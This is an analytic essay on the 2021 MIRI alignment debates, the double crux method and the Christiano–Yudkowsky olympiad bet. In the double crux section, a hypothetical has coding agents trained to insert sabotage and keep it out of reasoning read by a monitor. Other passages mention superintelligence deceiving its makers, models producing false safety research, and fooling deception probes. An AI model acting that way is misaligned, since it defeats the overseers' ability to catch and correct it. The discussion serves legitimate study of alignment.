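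A misunderstanding took up much of the first two days. Shah had brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an AI is unsure what people want and learns by watching and asking them. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI stops accepting correction once it has learned enough, which is fine only if it has learned the right thing. Shah agreed, and realised that he had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense. They then established that an AI can, in principle, maximise a goal it is still learning about. Shah also found that he had misread an earlier remark of Yudkowsky's to mean that any plan for building nanomachines is dangerous, whoever produces it. Yudkowsky had meant that reading a plan offers little protection when a hostile superintelligence wrote it.

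Soares also asked Shah to explain, in terms that MIRI would accept, what made the rest of the problem hard. Shah wrote that developers cannot train directly on what people would really want, and that even if they could, the AI might learn some other goal that matched it in training but diverged from it later. Soares called this explanation "passable".

Shah still could not see where Yudkowsky's confidence came from. Each step of the argument convinced him that something could go wrong, but not that it almost certainly would. Yudkowsky replied that when people work with powerful forces, most of their surprises are bad ones. An engineer's mistake about a rocket, for example, rarely makes it perform better than expected. He also applied the rule about expected evidence that he had written about years before, arguing that since people who start on a hard problem predictably begin cheerful and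 become gloomier, they should save time and become gloomy now. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he understood that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone.

The rule covers only the changes that people expect in their own beliefs, so it supports Yudkowsky's argument less than he suggested. Yudkowsky expected Shah to become gloomier, but Shah's estimate broke the rule only if Shah expected that too. Yudkowsky would first have had to persuade him that the history of rockets and failed software projects was a good guide to alignment, which was part of what they were arguing about.

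Shah stated the disagreement most clearly on 13 November, when he said that he would be very pessimistic too if he accepted three premises: that superintelligence was coming soon, that it would pursue a bad goal by default, and that nobody had a realistic way to prevent this. He rejected the second and third. A little later he added that his optimism came largely from doubting that a very capable AI must pursue its goals so coherently that corrigibility could not work. He offered to discuss this, but Yudkowsky instead asked how people and AIs together could supervise another AI.

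That question led them to a training method called debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person rewards the one with the better answer. Yudkowsky expected language models trained on text and human judgements to fall short of the reasoning needed to invent new technology, and something like his enlarged MuZero to end the world first. Shah thought that training on text would eventually produce such reasoning, though he agreed that the simple version he had described would be too slow to compete. This was one of the few predictions in the log about systems that someone might soon build. But Yudkowsky exempted models with even fairly small changes to their design, including any named GPT-5, so his prediction is hard to test against the GPT-5 models that OpenAI has since released.

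Shah and Yudkowsky later returned to a question that Ngo and Yudkowsky had left open, whether a model that could do science would have something goal-directed inside it, as human scientists do. As an alternative, Shah sketched a system with beliefs about the universe and ways of deriving new claims from old ones. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone who had to invent the alternative on the spot understood the problem better than he did. Shah's need to improvise is weak evidence about what training would produce, and both men acknowledged that important parts of how neural networks learn were still unclear.

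### One detailed future or many

The closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), revealed a disagreement about how to reason about the future. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, observed that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of what would happen, which he called his "mainline", while other participants often seemed to offer statements that were merely not absurd. Vaniver had the impression that Ngo was answering excessive pessimism with excessive optimism for balance, without saying what he expected.

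Christiano said that he thought in terms of a broad spread of possible worlds, and that neat stories which fit everything usually don't work well. He suggested that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that should hold in all these worlds. When someone describes a hopeful scenario, Yudkowsky notices where it breaks a regularity and calls that feature improbable. The other person sees the same feature as one more arbitrary detail in a story that was never likely to be right in every detail. Asking each of them for a mainline doesn't resolve this, because every fully specified future is improbable.

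Shah was more critical. He understood a mainline to be one confident view of the future that answers many different questions, and he thought this was obviously a bad way to reason about something so uncertain. Ideal reasoners keep many hypotheses and shift weight between them as evidence arrives. Nobody can do that perfectly, but Shah saw no reason to keep only one hypothesis because of that. He tried instead to base his probabilities on specific worlds he found plausible, and to check them for consistency.

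Soares replied that people who consider many possibilities at once usually do it by listing properties, and can lose track of which properties are incompatible. For example, someone might claim to be picturing a number that is both odd and even. Pointing out that 7 is odd and 14 is even doesn't help, because they need to produce one number that is both. Soares thought almost nobody visibly tried to do the equivalent for hopeful stories about AI. He asked Shah to describe one good future to Yudkowsky in full detail the next time they talked.

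Suppose someone gives an AI a 50% chance of being powerful enough to save the world and a 50% chance of being safe. If they treat the two as independent, they get a 25% chance that it is both. But the right figure could be anywhere from zero, if the powerful systems are exactly the unsafe ones, to 50%, if they are exactly the safe ones. If it is zero, trying to describe a single AI with both properties ought to expose the problem.

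Yudkowsky told Shah that a consistent story about mechanisms always gives a less optimistic forecast than freely combining attractive properties. Shah accepted this but found it too weak to matter, because freely combining all the most optimistic properties would put the chance of doom near zero, and his own estimate was far higher. He argued that his estimate could be wrong in either direction, so Yudkowsky would need evidence that he was biased towards optimism to show that it was still too low. Vaniver answered that Yudkowsky thinks nearly everyone has this bias unless they show otherwise. As an embarrassing example of his own, Vaniver said he had once refused to believe Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions, until someone made him write out a complete voting rule.

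John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a milder defence of mainlines. When mathematicians write down conditions for a system, they look for one example that satisfies them all, to check that the conditions are consistent. A detailed picture of the future can serve the same purpose without being likely. Shah agreed that this was very useful, but said he wouldn't call it a mainline prediction. Vaniver also retreated to the claim that a mainline is worth having for this subject, just as a start-up benefits from a plan it doesn't expect to follow exactly.

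So the dispute about method narrowed, at least between Shah and his critics in the thread. Soares's request was reasonable, since a detailed success story would show whether the optimists' assumptions fit together. But it could not show how probable success was, which was the main disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky. The demand for detail was also awkward for Yudkowsky. When Shah asked which bad goal the enlarged MuZero would pursue, he replied that it would be hard to guess and offered to make up some "weird false specifics". Shah thought this wouldn't change his mind much and agreed that a lack of good concrete stories did not make anyone safe. Optimists could likewise argue that their own lack of detailed success stories did not mean alignment would fail.

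### What participants and readers concluded

Ngo thought that different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited his talks with Yudkowsky, and that more debate would probably run into the same problem. He judged that it would be more productive to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions, find new explanations for them, and so identify clearer cruxes. He recommended this even though he did not find Yudkowsky's central intuitions compelling. The recommendation rests on the possibility that Yudkowsky knows something he can't explain, which would be a good reason to do the work. But someone who tries to derive the conclusions and fails won't know whether they have found an error or have not yet understood the theory.

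Christiano attributed the difference to a moderate gap in how he and Yudkowsky think and a larger one in how they communicate, including their standards for discussion. He had joined the discussion because he felt that Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking about the future. Shah objected when a commenter implied that other researchers relied on Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals. Shah said that he tried to break his own proposals and disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of them. He usually didn't ask Yudkowsky, because he didn't expect the answer to be useful. He expected the same to be true of Christiano and Ngo.

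A commenter on LessWrong later wrote that the conversations had produced good work and led many readers to update their views, but had "not really changed the mind of the people doing the arguing". This matches the logs on the main question, though the commenter was reporting an impression and gave no figures for readers. The commenter also thought it plausible that real agreement would take ten to a hundred times as much work. Someone else replied that experts from very different schools often talk for a week, but that he would not expect a week to produce agreement. He wanted some of them to spend six months on it and do little else. Nobody in that exchange gave an example of a longer attempt that had worked.

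One LessWrong reviewer, who had helped to edit an early version of a log, already agreed with most of Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments but regretted not having engaged with the dialogues more closely. Doing so might have prevented what the reviewer called one of the biggest mistakes of their life, investing in a community of researchers whose plans, jobs and funding assume that those arguments are false. The reviewer wished that the dialogues had asked what to do if Yudkowsky was right, instead of returning each time to why some proposal would fail. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had turned out to be quite wrong, because language models were fairly intelligent without having goals. Both had strong views, so neither case shows the logs persuading an undecided reader.

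The broad division was still visible in 2026, when Christiano's warning about superintelligence was more conditional than the one from MIRI's Aaron Scher.

### What the conversations produced

The conversations did better at clarifying positions. Yudkowsky told Ngo plainly that his case did not depend on recursive self-improvement as the route to human-level AI, although a reader of the 2008 debate could easily have thought it did. Shah at first misunderstood why Yudkowsky thought certain proposals were doomed, but he ended with an understanding that Soares could accept. Shah also said the discussion showed him that people might want corrigibility for two separate reasons: to survive their mistakes, or to help an AI work out what they want. Yudkowsky didn't find that distinction especially useful.

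The detailed scenarios seem to have helped more than the general arguments. Tallinn, who was following the discussion, said he had learned a few things from the abstract parts, but that progress had felt more tangible while Shah and Yudkowsky were working through the enlarged MuZero scenario. In that part, Shah could say which steps he accepted.

Some participants and readers later wrote new work. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote "Consequentialism & Corrigibility" shortly after the first Ngo conversation and partly in response to it. The post sketches a way to build an AI that is both capable and corrigible, which Yudkowsky had argued is very hard to do. In the closing thread, Byrnes asked whether anyone could show that his approach was fundamentally doomed, rather than dependent on hard problems that people might still solve. One reader replied that they were less sure what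 "corrigibility" meant after some of the newer dialogues, and asked Byrnes to describe what a corrigible AI would do.

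## Double crux: the method and the evidence for it

When Shah asked Yudkowsky in 2021 whether refuting one argument would change his overall view, he was asking the central question of double crux, a method developed some years earlier by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Duncan Sabien, then at CFAR, described the method publicly in *Double Crux* (2017) and hoped it would help people think about complicated subjects such as existential risk. Many people who learned it at workshops say it helped them. But there is little evidence that it resolves disagreements better than ordinary careful conversation, and almost none of that evidence comes from alignment.

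### How the method works

When two people disagree about a statement, A, they look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Sabien's example is school uniforms. One person supports them because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks they don't. If each would change their mind about uniforms given evidence that they were wrong on this point, they have found a double crux. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, they look for a crux of B, and continue until they reach something they can research.

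They don't have to settle B to succeed. In his version for CFAR's handbook, also titled *Double Crux*, Sabien counts it as a win when both people accept the same if-then statements: if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they don't, schools shouldn't. This is a lower standard than convergence. Ruth and Omar met it in their first conversation but were still 51 points apart.

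Sabien thinks the method also requires both people to accept that they might be wrong, assume that the other is sincere, believe that the question has an answer, and be curious about it. In an ordinary argument, each person guesses which beliefs the other's position depends on and attacks those, while hiding the weak points in their own. Sabien considers this wasteful because people know their own reasons far better than an opponent does, so it is quicker for each to say what would change their mind.

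The handbook gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalise it. Define the terms, choose a specific test case and, where possible, discuss what to do instead of what to believe.
3. Seek double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes alone and then compare lists, or they can search together by saying what would make them stop believing something.
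4. "Resonate". Each person imagines that B is true and then that it is false, and checks whether their mind would really change.
5. Repeat.

### An example from alignment

Suppose Ruth and Omar now work for the same AI company. Its AI agents write code, and people review every change. A second model, called the monitor, reads the reasoning the agents write down as they work and flags anything suspicious. Omar is 85% confident that the company could safely rely on the monitor alone, and Ruth is 30% confident.

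"Safely" is vague, so they ask instead whether the company should stop human review of its internal testing tools for three months. They also agree that the danger they mean is sabotage, a flaw that an agent inserts on purpose.

Then each lists their reasons alone. Omar writes that the monitor would catch nearly all sabotage, that tired reviewers miss plenty anyway, and that no agent has yet sabotaged anything. Ruth fears that an agent could leave its plan out of its written reasoning, that reviewers notice problems nobody thought to look for, and that the company would soon drop review of more important code. The first item on each list is about whether the monitor would catch sabotage, so they draft a candidate for B: if researchers tell an agent to hide flaws in its code, the monitor will flag at least 95% of them. Omar expects this to be true and Ruth expects it to be false.

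Next they imagine the results. Omar finds that he would want to keep the reviewers if the monitor failed. Ruth finds that she would want to keep them even if it caught 99 flaws out of 100. She thinks the test is too easy, because an agent that is openly following an instruction to cheat has no particular reason to hide the cheating in its reasoning. So the statement is a crux for Omar but not for Ruth.

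They therefore repeat the search and write a harder test. A separate team will train agents to insert flaws and reward them for keeping any sign of this out of their written reasoning. The agents will then produce 100 flawed changes and 100 sound ones. The monitor passes if it flags at least 95 of the flawed changes and no more than 10 of the sound ones. Ruth and Omar imagine each result. Ruth is now willing to try three months without reviewers if the monitor passes, and Omar would keep the reviewers if it fails. They write down both if-then statements and can have an answer within weeks.

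Imagining the results is an easy step to skip, but without it Ruth and Omar would have run an experiment that could only have changed Omar's mind. Their disagreement is also much easier to resolve than the main dispute about alignment, because they want the same thing, are choosing a policy for three months, and can reverse it if it goes badly. A pass would provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would deceive its makers.

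### The many-supports objection

The main criticism came from Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, in *Contra double crux* (October 2017). He argued that reasonable people seldom have a crux at all on difficult topics. His own confidence that God does not exist, or that a tax should rise, came from weighing many considerations for and against. He would usually keep his conclusion even if he lost the most important one. If single cruxes are rare, two people who disagree will very rarely share one.

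Suppose someone starts at 50% on a claim and reaches 80% because of five independent pieces of evidence of equal strength. In terms of odds, they have gone from 1:1 to 4:1. Each piece must multiply the odds by the same factor, and five such factors multiply to 4, so each is the fifth root of 4, or about 1.32. If one piece turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 4 ÷ 1.32, which is about 3:1, and the person's confidence falls only from 80% to 75%. The effect is larger if a piece of evidence turns out to point just as strongly the other way:

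| Pieces of evidence affected | Confidence if they are worthless | Confidence if they point the other way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 75% | 70% |
| Two | 70% | 57% |
| Three | 64% | 43% |
| Four | 57% | 30% |
| Five | 50% | 20% |

An opponent would have to reverse three of the five pieces of evidence to make this person think the claim is probably false. Someone who began at 20% would have needed stronger evidence to reach 80%, and losing one piece would take them down to 70%, but no single piece would be a crux for them either.

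Lewis's next objection was that a crux for one person may not be a crux for the other. In his example from alignment, he and Carl Shulman had bet money on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but he saw no reason why Shulman should do the same, since Shulman might have other grounds for a favourable view.

The structure of the argument for catastrophe could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose the argument has five independent steps and catastrophe follows only if all of them hold. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% must give each step about 96%, because 0.96 to the fifth power is roughly 0.8. If she decided that any one step was false, her estimate would fall to zero, so every step is a crux for her. An optimist at 20% might spread his doubts evenly and give each step about 72%. If she completely convinced him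 of one step, his estimate would rise only from 20% to 28%, even though that step is a crux for her.

Lewis also pointed out that people often disagree about how strongly a consideration counts, even when they agree on which side it supports. An argument might persuade one person that a claim is likely and another that it is almost certain. Sabien's instructions allow for differences in confidence, but Lewis thought it hard to say exactly what the crux would be between "somewhat confident" and "almost certain". Much of the difficulty between Shah and Yudkowsky was of this kind.

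As an alternative, Lewis described how the best philosophers he knew argued. Each person offers the considerations that seem strongest to them. They rank these by how much changing their mind on each would alter the conclusion and how likely they are to do so, then discuss them in order. They move on when a topic stops being productive, and sometimes they pause to read about it. They don't have to find a claim that would reverse both sides' conclusions. Sabien put the overlap with double crux at about 85%, and Lewis put it at 25%. So they disagreed partly about what "double crux" covers, and Lewis complained that its defenders tended to credit it with every good habit of conversation.

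### What CFAR's instructors replied

In the comments on Lewis's post, Sabien accepted that the frequency of double cruxes mattered a great deal. He said he would value the method highly if people could find one in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it at 10% to 25%. But he reported that people at workshops found double cruxes far more often than they had expected. He thought this was because a single consideration often outweighs all the others, and most beliefs don't come from carefully weighing many reasons. He said people tend to change their minds suddenly and then collect further justifications, because a list of twenty reasons looks more impressive than one, but many of those reasons have no effect on the belief.

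Sabien admitted that this theory predicts less benefit for people who weigh evidence carefully. Lewis went further and argued that finding a crux should worry such people. If experts on a question don't think it depends on one consideration, two people who agree that it does may both be giving that consideration too much weight. Resolving their disagreement about it could make them more confident and move them further from the truth.

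Eli Tyre, the instructor who had done the most recent work on the method, had a better answer to the objection that a belief can have many supports. He has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If he discovered that he was on the Moon, all of those reasons would become irrelevant to the objects around him, although none would be false. Reasons that look separate can depend on one background assumption that people rarely think to state. Tyre thought that many stubborn disagreements have this structure, because the two sides differ about which evidence matters.

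Alignment seems to have at least one assumption of this kind. Omar may have five observations suggesting that AI models are becoming easier to direct, but all five bear on superintelligence only if today's models are a guide to how it will behave. Suppose Omar is 80% confident of a good outcome overall and would be at 50% if today's models were no guide at all. Undermining one observation might lower his confidence by five points, while undermining the assumption would lower it by thirty. He still wouldn't be a pessimist, so the assumption is not a strict crux, but it is far better to discuss than any of the observations.

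If two people each have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds, *Double Crux* advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. Another member of CFAR's staff thought of cruxes as a matter of degree and said that a typical belief has many. Allowing for many partial cruxes makes the method more realistic, but also harder to distinguish from discussing the most important considerations first, which Lewis recommended.

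Lewis proposed a test of whether people were finding real cruxes. If a belief B is impossible without its crux C, then B cannot be more likely than C. Someone who is 90% confident that raising taxes would be bad, and who calls "it would cause a recession" a crux while giving that only 60%, is contradicting themselves. Lewis offered 5-to-1 odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule. But the rule is too strict for the way most people use the word "crux". Whether it holds depends on what "changing one's mind" means, although Lewis said that nothing in his argument did. If it means falling below 50%, a person can consistently hold B at 75% and C at 60%. They might be certain of B if C is true and give it 37.5% if C is false, and 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 75%.

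The instructors also blamed the written version. Sabien said that CFAR taught the method fairly well in person and had published the post because people kept asking for one, but had not expected it to be very good. He thought it almost trivially true that nobody could learn the technique from the published material alone. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observed that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth and that it had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR. The instructors may be right, but that would limit what the method can do for alignment, where much of the argument takes place in writing between people who have never attended a workshop together.

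### The evidence from workshops

By October 2017 CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses at conferences. Sabien argued that critics were ignoring this experience, and noted that CFAR had kept this class while dropping others that did not prove useful. CFAR also shared participant data in the discussion. By Lewis's summary, the data suggested that about half of participants found a double crux, and that those who found a disagreement or a double crux tended to rate the conversation as more valuable.

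Half would be in the range that Sabien considered very good. But the participants judged whether they had found a double crux, and they may have counted partial ones. The association with valuable conversations is hard to interpret, because two people who are getting on well will probably find it easier to identify why they disagree. Lewis added that participants had often paid a lot to attend, that they enjoyed the company, and that CFAR's staff were evaluating something they had invented. He harshly compared the evidence to testimonials for alternative medicine, though he acknowledged that double crux, unlike some of those treatments, doesn't contradict known physics. He was right that testimonials alone cannot show whether the method adds anything to a friendly, careful discussion.

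Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but most of the cases he could recall were between CFAR staff. He attributed this to their familiarity with the technique, though it could equally be because colleagues share goals, vocabulary and many background beliefs, which would make their disagreements easier to resolve by any method. Tyre also reported that people who attended his full-day sessions became much better at double crux, judging by his own impression and by the number of conversations that ended in resolution. He thought most of the value came from using parts of the method in normal conversation, such as asking oneself what would change one's mind. He was not convinced that double crux was the best framework for resolving disagreements, and he more often used techniques that require nothing special from the other person.

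CFAR made one informal comparison, at a workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the group as usual, while Sabien discussed with the other half how honest conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. When the participants later tried to resolve real disagreements, the double crux group did noticeably better. Sabien gave no figures and did not say how CFAR divided the participants. The people who ran the comparison believed in the method. The second group had also received training, so the comparison did not test double crux against ordinary discussion.

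The result may be evidence for operationalisation, the second of the method's five steps, rather than for the search for a shared crux that gives the method its name. Sabien's main impression was that the second group lacked an instruction to turn their disagreement into concrete observations or predictions. That may explain the difference between the groups, and people can follow such an instruction without looking for a shared crux.

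Sabien said he wanted to see double crux tested against direct teaching of good debate principles. Such a test could randomly assign pairs of people to double crux, to general advice that included operationalisation, or to ordinary discussion, and record each person's probabilities before and after. It would also need some questions with known answers, because a method could make people agree more often on wrong answers. Lewis offered 4-to-1 odds that if CFAR ever produced a publishable study, it would show no benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance. One commenter was willing to bet against him if someone like Paul Christiano or Holden Karnofsky judged the quality of the data.

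No such trial seems to have followed. When the handbook chapter appeared on LessWrong in 2022, Sabien still described the method as preliminary and wrote that it "has yet to receive formal study".

### Attempts to use it on alignment

Readers who doubted the method often asked to see it working. One asked for at least three real, public examples and received several hypothetical ones, about a driver's road rage, an untidy house and a grant two people had to divide. Sabien complained that no sceptic had ever asked him to do a double crux in public.

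The two written-up examples that came up in the discussion of Lewis's post were both about the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong and CFAR, not about alignment. In one, Sarah Constantin described a conversation with John Salvatier about the community's intellectual value, much of it about whether Salvatier's own project was making progress. Lewis couldn't find a double crux in her account. Constantin might have accepted that the project was going well and still doubted the community, since one good project might not be enough. Even if Salvatier had admitted that it was going badly, he might still have thought the community was a good place for his next attempt. The other example was an exchange between two LessWrong users about the community. Lewis thought they had argued admirably but that what they called cruxes were simply considerations they found important.

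On alignment, people have mostly used pieces of the method. Shah's question to Yudkowsky was one. Another came in 2025, in the comments under "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem", a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. A more optimistic commenter wrote that their disagreement "isn't reducible to 1-5 double cruxes", because they rejected too many parts of Hubinger's worldview. The commenter then listed candidates for their biggest cruxes anyway, and said that it would be bad news for their view if any of these claims was wrong:

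- Each generation of models will help people align the next one, with less and less effort in the cases where people can still check the results.
- The values of successive generations will stay close together instead of drifting apart.
- Models will continue to improve in roughly even steps, as people perceive them, perhaps with one or two larger jumps but without constant acceleration.
- Models that seem aligned will not produce false safety research without leaving visible signs of it in their reasoning.

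These are single cruxes. To turn one into a double crux, Hubinger would have to say that he would become much more optimistic if it proved true. He could reasonably refuse, for the same reason that the optimist at 20% hardly moved in the earlier calculation. Here it is the optimist's case that needs every step to hold, so a pessimist could grant one step and still expect another to fail.

The list was useful anyway, because Hubinger learned from it which arguments would matter to the commenter. The commenter granted that developers still depend heavily on people to catch alignment problems, and said that this should reduce confidence in the optimistic view. The list also led towards a test of whether weaker overseers can align stronger models. A full test might have to wait for superhuman systems, but the commenter suggested that researchers could perhaps start now, with the older Anthropic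 model Opus 3 as the weak overseer.

Developers use probes, simple tools that read a model's internal activity, to detect things like deception. The commenter also predicted, though their view did not depend on it, that developers could train models against probe readings to a significant extent without ill effects. A common worry is that this would only teach models to fool the probes. The clearest change of mind in the exchange came from research by Cundy and Gleave, which had made the commenter much less worried about this.

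More time might help some of these conversations. After the MIRI conversations, one reader proposed six months of discussion, which would take a combined year of researchers' time per pair. That could be worthwhile if the obstacle is an assumption neither person has managed to state, as in Tyre's Moon example. It would help much less if the pair have already found their crux but can't check it.

### Where the method fits

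Tyre, who taught double crux, thought it was best suited to disagreements about what to do between two people with similar goals. CFAR's examples of suitable topics included whether to revive a website or build a new one, and what a start-up should work on next. The nearest equivalents in alignment are decisions inside a research team or a company, such as which safeguard to drop, which experiment to run first, or what result should delay the release of a model. People making these decisions can name a result that would change the decision, and they can often get it within weeks.

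One sceptic on LessWrong objected that almost every real disagreement is either too easy for double crux, because someone can look up the answer, or too hard, because it comes down to values or to how people reason. Research on current models provides more questions between these extremes than the objection allows. For example, informed people disagree about whether a monitor catches hidden sabotage, which is an empirical question whose answer nobody can look up. The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about Cyc was similar.

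But their dispute about which abstractions to trust was the harder kind. Another reader of Sabien's post asked what happens when two people have different standards for what counts as evidence. Each crux should lead them back towards those standards, and they would then need a shared way to choose between the standards. Ngo and Yudkowsky reached roughly this point when they argued about successful predictions. Double crux could have brought them there sooner, which would have had some value, but it doesn't include a way to make that choice.

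The method also does badly when a crux can't be tested until it is too late. Ruth and Omar's original crux was that a system which behaves well under supervision will stop behaving well once it is far more capable than people. This fully satisfies Sabien's definition, but testing it directly requires the dangerous system. They can look for a weaker claim about existing models, but they may disagree as strongly about how much that claim should count as they did about the original. An eight-week adversarial collaboration later measured how much cruxes of this kind would move people's estimates of AI risk.

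Even when a dispute is suitable for double crux, a conversation may be the wrong place to start. A reader of the handbook described a discussion with several practitioners of the method about whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, yet they searched their own beliefs for a testable crux when they should have consulted a textbook.

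## The bet on the mathematical olympiad

In February 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky published a bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score in July 2025, an outcome Yudkowsky had considered more likely than Christiano had. The two men had been looking for a prediction that would show whether AI progress would be smooth, but the olympiad was a weak test of that.

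### The argument behind the bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra explained the difference using the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano expected a new technology to begin with poor prototypes and change the world only after a lot of investment. He thought AI had already had its first flight, and that AI systems would speed up research for years before any could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought the first flight happened one day, and that nobody at the time could have predicted it from the history of travel. He expected artificial general intelligence to arrive like that, possibly before AI had made much difference to the economy.

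Carl Shulman, who mostly sided with Christiano here, argued that very large jumps from a single idea are rare in any field with thousands of contributors, including computer science. He argued that it would be a further unlikely coincidence for one to happen just as AI was starting to improve itself. Some of the evidence came from AI Impacts, a research group that had looked for sudden jumps in measures such as the size of ships and the length of bridges. Yudkowsky didn't think bridges were relevant. The disagreement resembled his 2008 dispute with Hanson about which abstractions to trust, but this time both sides tried to settle it with a bet.

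### The search

In September 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent much of two days trying to agree on terms for a bet. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who reason as Christiano does. This frustrated Christiano, who thought that anyone who believed it should be able to name a prediction that such reasoning would get wrong.

Cotra suggested taking a set of AI benchmarks with known trends relating model size to score, and betting on how many would break above their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted their forecasts would differ. Both thought their own theory fitted ordinary reality, so both would look up the past data and forecast from that. He also expected benchmark scores to stay on trend because researchers work to raise those particular scores, even when the scores stop reflecting real ability.

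Yudkowsky wanted to hear where Christiano would bet against superforecasters, generalist forecasters selected for an accurate record on short-range questions. Christiano was happy to bet against them on machine learning, but he didn't know whether they had made any public forecasts about it. Shulman pointed to an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yudkowsky still wouldn't promise to take the other side of Christiano's bets, because he might disagree with the superforecasters in the same direction as Christiano.

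Yudkowsky proposed working backwards from how each of them pictured the end. If a company spent $10 trillion on training one model, or if fairly good programmers commonly earned $20 million a year, he would feel he was living in Christiano's world. But Christiano's theory did not imply that either would happen soon, so Yudkowsky could lose a bet on these events but not win one. Christiano later said that he didn't expect many programmers to earn even $10 million, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model until after people had faced the danger from AI.

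A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, looked more promising. Yudkowsky could easily imagine one appearing while the economy grew as usual. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that it would come before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. However, Yudkowsky was mainly confident that the world would end before growth took off. He gave only a 40% to 65% chance that anyone would prove the hypothesis by then, depending on how much time was left. In many of the futures he expected, there would be no proof or boom, and nobody would be left to settle the bet. He also worried that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI. On 24 September Christiano said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much anyway.

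They came closest to agreement over sudden gains in efficiency. Christiano said he would be surprised if, a few years later, one clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, would have contradicted this prediction when it appeared. Christiano checked the original paper and found that it would have. By his reading, it was worth about 100 times as much computing power for translation from English to German, and about 10 times for English to French. This surprised him, but he kept his prediction because he expected such gains to shrink as a field became more crowded. He said it would count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, by a factor of ten on translation the following year.

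Yudkowsky then invented a detailed scenario in which DeepMind released a superb translation program in 2023, to find out in advance what Christiano would ask. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's existing translator was by then, and whether others had been working hard on the same task. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the comparison they needed, because it might mean training an expensive model just to measure the improvement. He felt they were making progress, but they stopped for the day without agreeing on terms.

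### A point for Christiano

In early November Christiano and Yudkowsky had something like a bet after the fact. Yudkowsky had read about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, and said that, if true, it falsified Christiano's view. He first put the gain in efficiency at between tenfold and a hundredfold. Christiano replied that not many people had been working on that benchmark. If an outside estimate of a fourfold gain was right, efficiency had improved by factors of roughly four, two and four in successive years, which was not unusual. Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument hadn't stopped once the fourfold estimate came up. Yudkowsky admitted that it should have, and three weeks later he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point".

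During this argument, Christiano offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named. He expected to do better on practically any category of question they could specify. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to identify a future event about which Christiano would have strong opinions. When he asked about the state of machine translation in 2024, Christiano predicted a good, cheap product that made little money, and Yudkowsky had planned to say much the same about the money. Yudkowsky said he thought most of the future was hard to predict. Christiano accepted this but thought that if Yudkowsky spread his probability over more surprising outcomes, he had less left for boring ones and should lose a little credit whenever something boring happened.

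They found it easier to disagree about the past. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans were slower than cheetahs until they were intelligent enough to build vehicles, so an investor who wanted speed would have ignored them until very late. People might likewise fund useful but limited AI while the line of research that leads to superintelligence looked unprofitable. Christiano replied that what matters is when AI starts to replace researchers, which he expected to happen years before any takeover. He also thought that brains good at science are much like brains good at moving a body, and that a human brain in an elephant's body would beat a real elephant without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered if it was a crux. Christiano said that changing his mind about enough such questions would change his mind about takeoff. These questions were closer to the source of their disagreement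 than anything they had tried to bet on, but no contest or market was going to settle them.

### The terms

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano described the bet he and Yudkowsky eventually found. It came from an exchange in November 2021 about the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold at the olympiad. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, and have four and a half hours on each of two days. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky did not offer a number.

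Christiano reported that he and Yudkowsky had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make some surprising predictions too. They had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days", so in their only bet Christiano took the more extreme position. One commenter believed that most people in deep learning would give an even higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy and he would have loved Yudkowsky to be the contrarian. If the commenter was right, a win for Yudkowsky would show that he agreed with most of the field about mathematics, which is poor evidence for the parts of his theory that the field rejects.

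### One bit of credit

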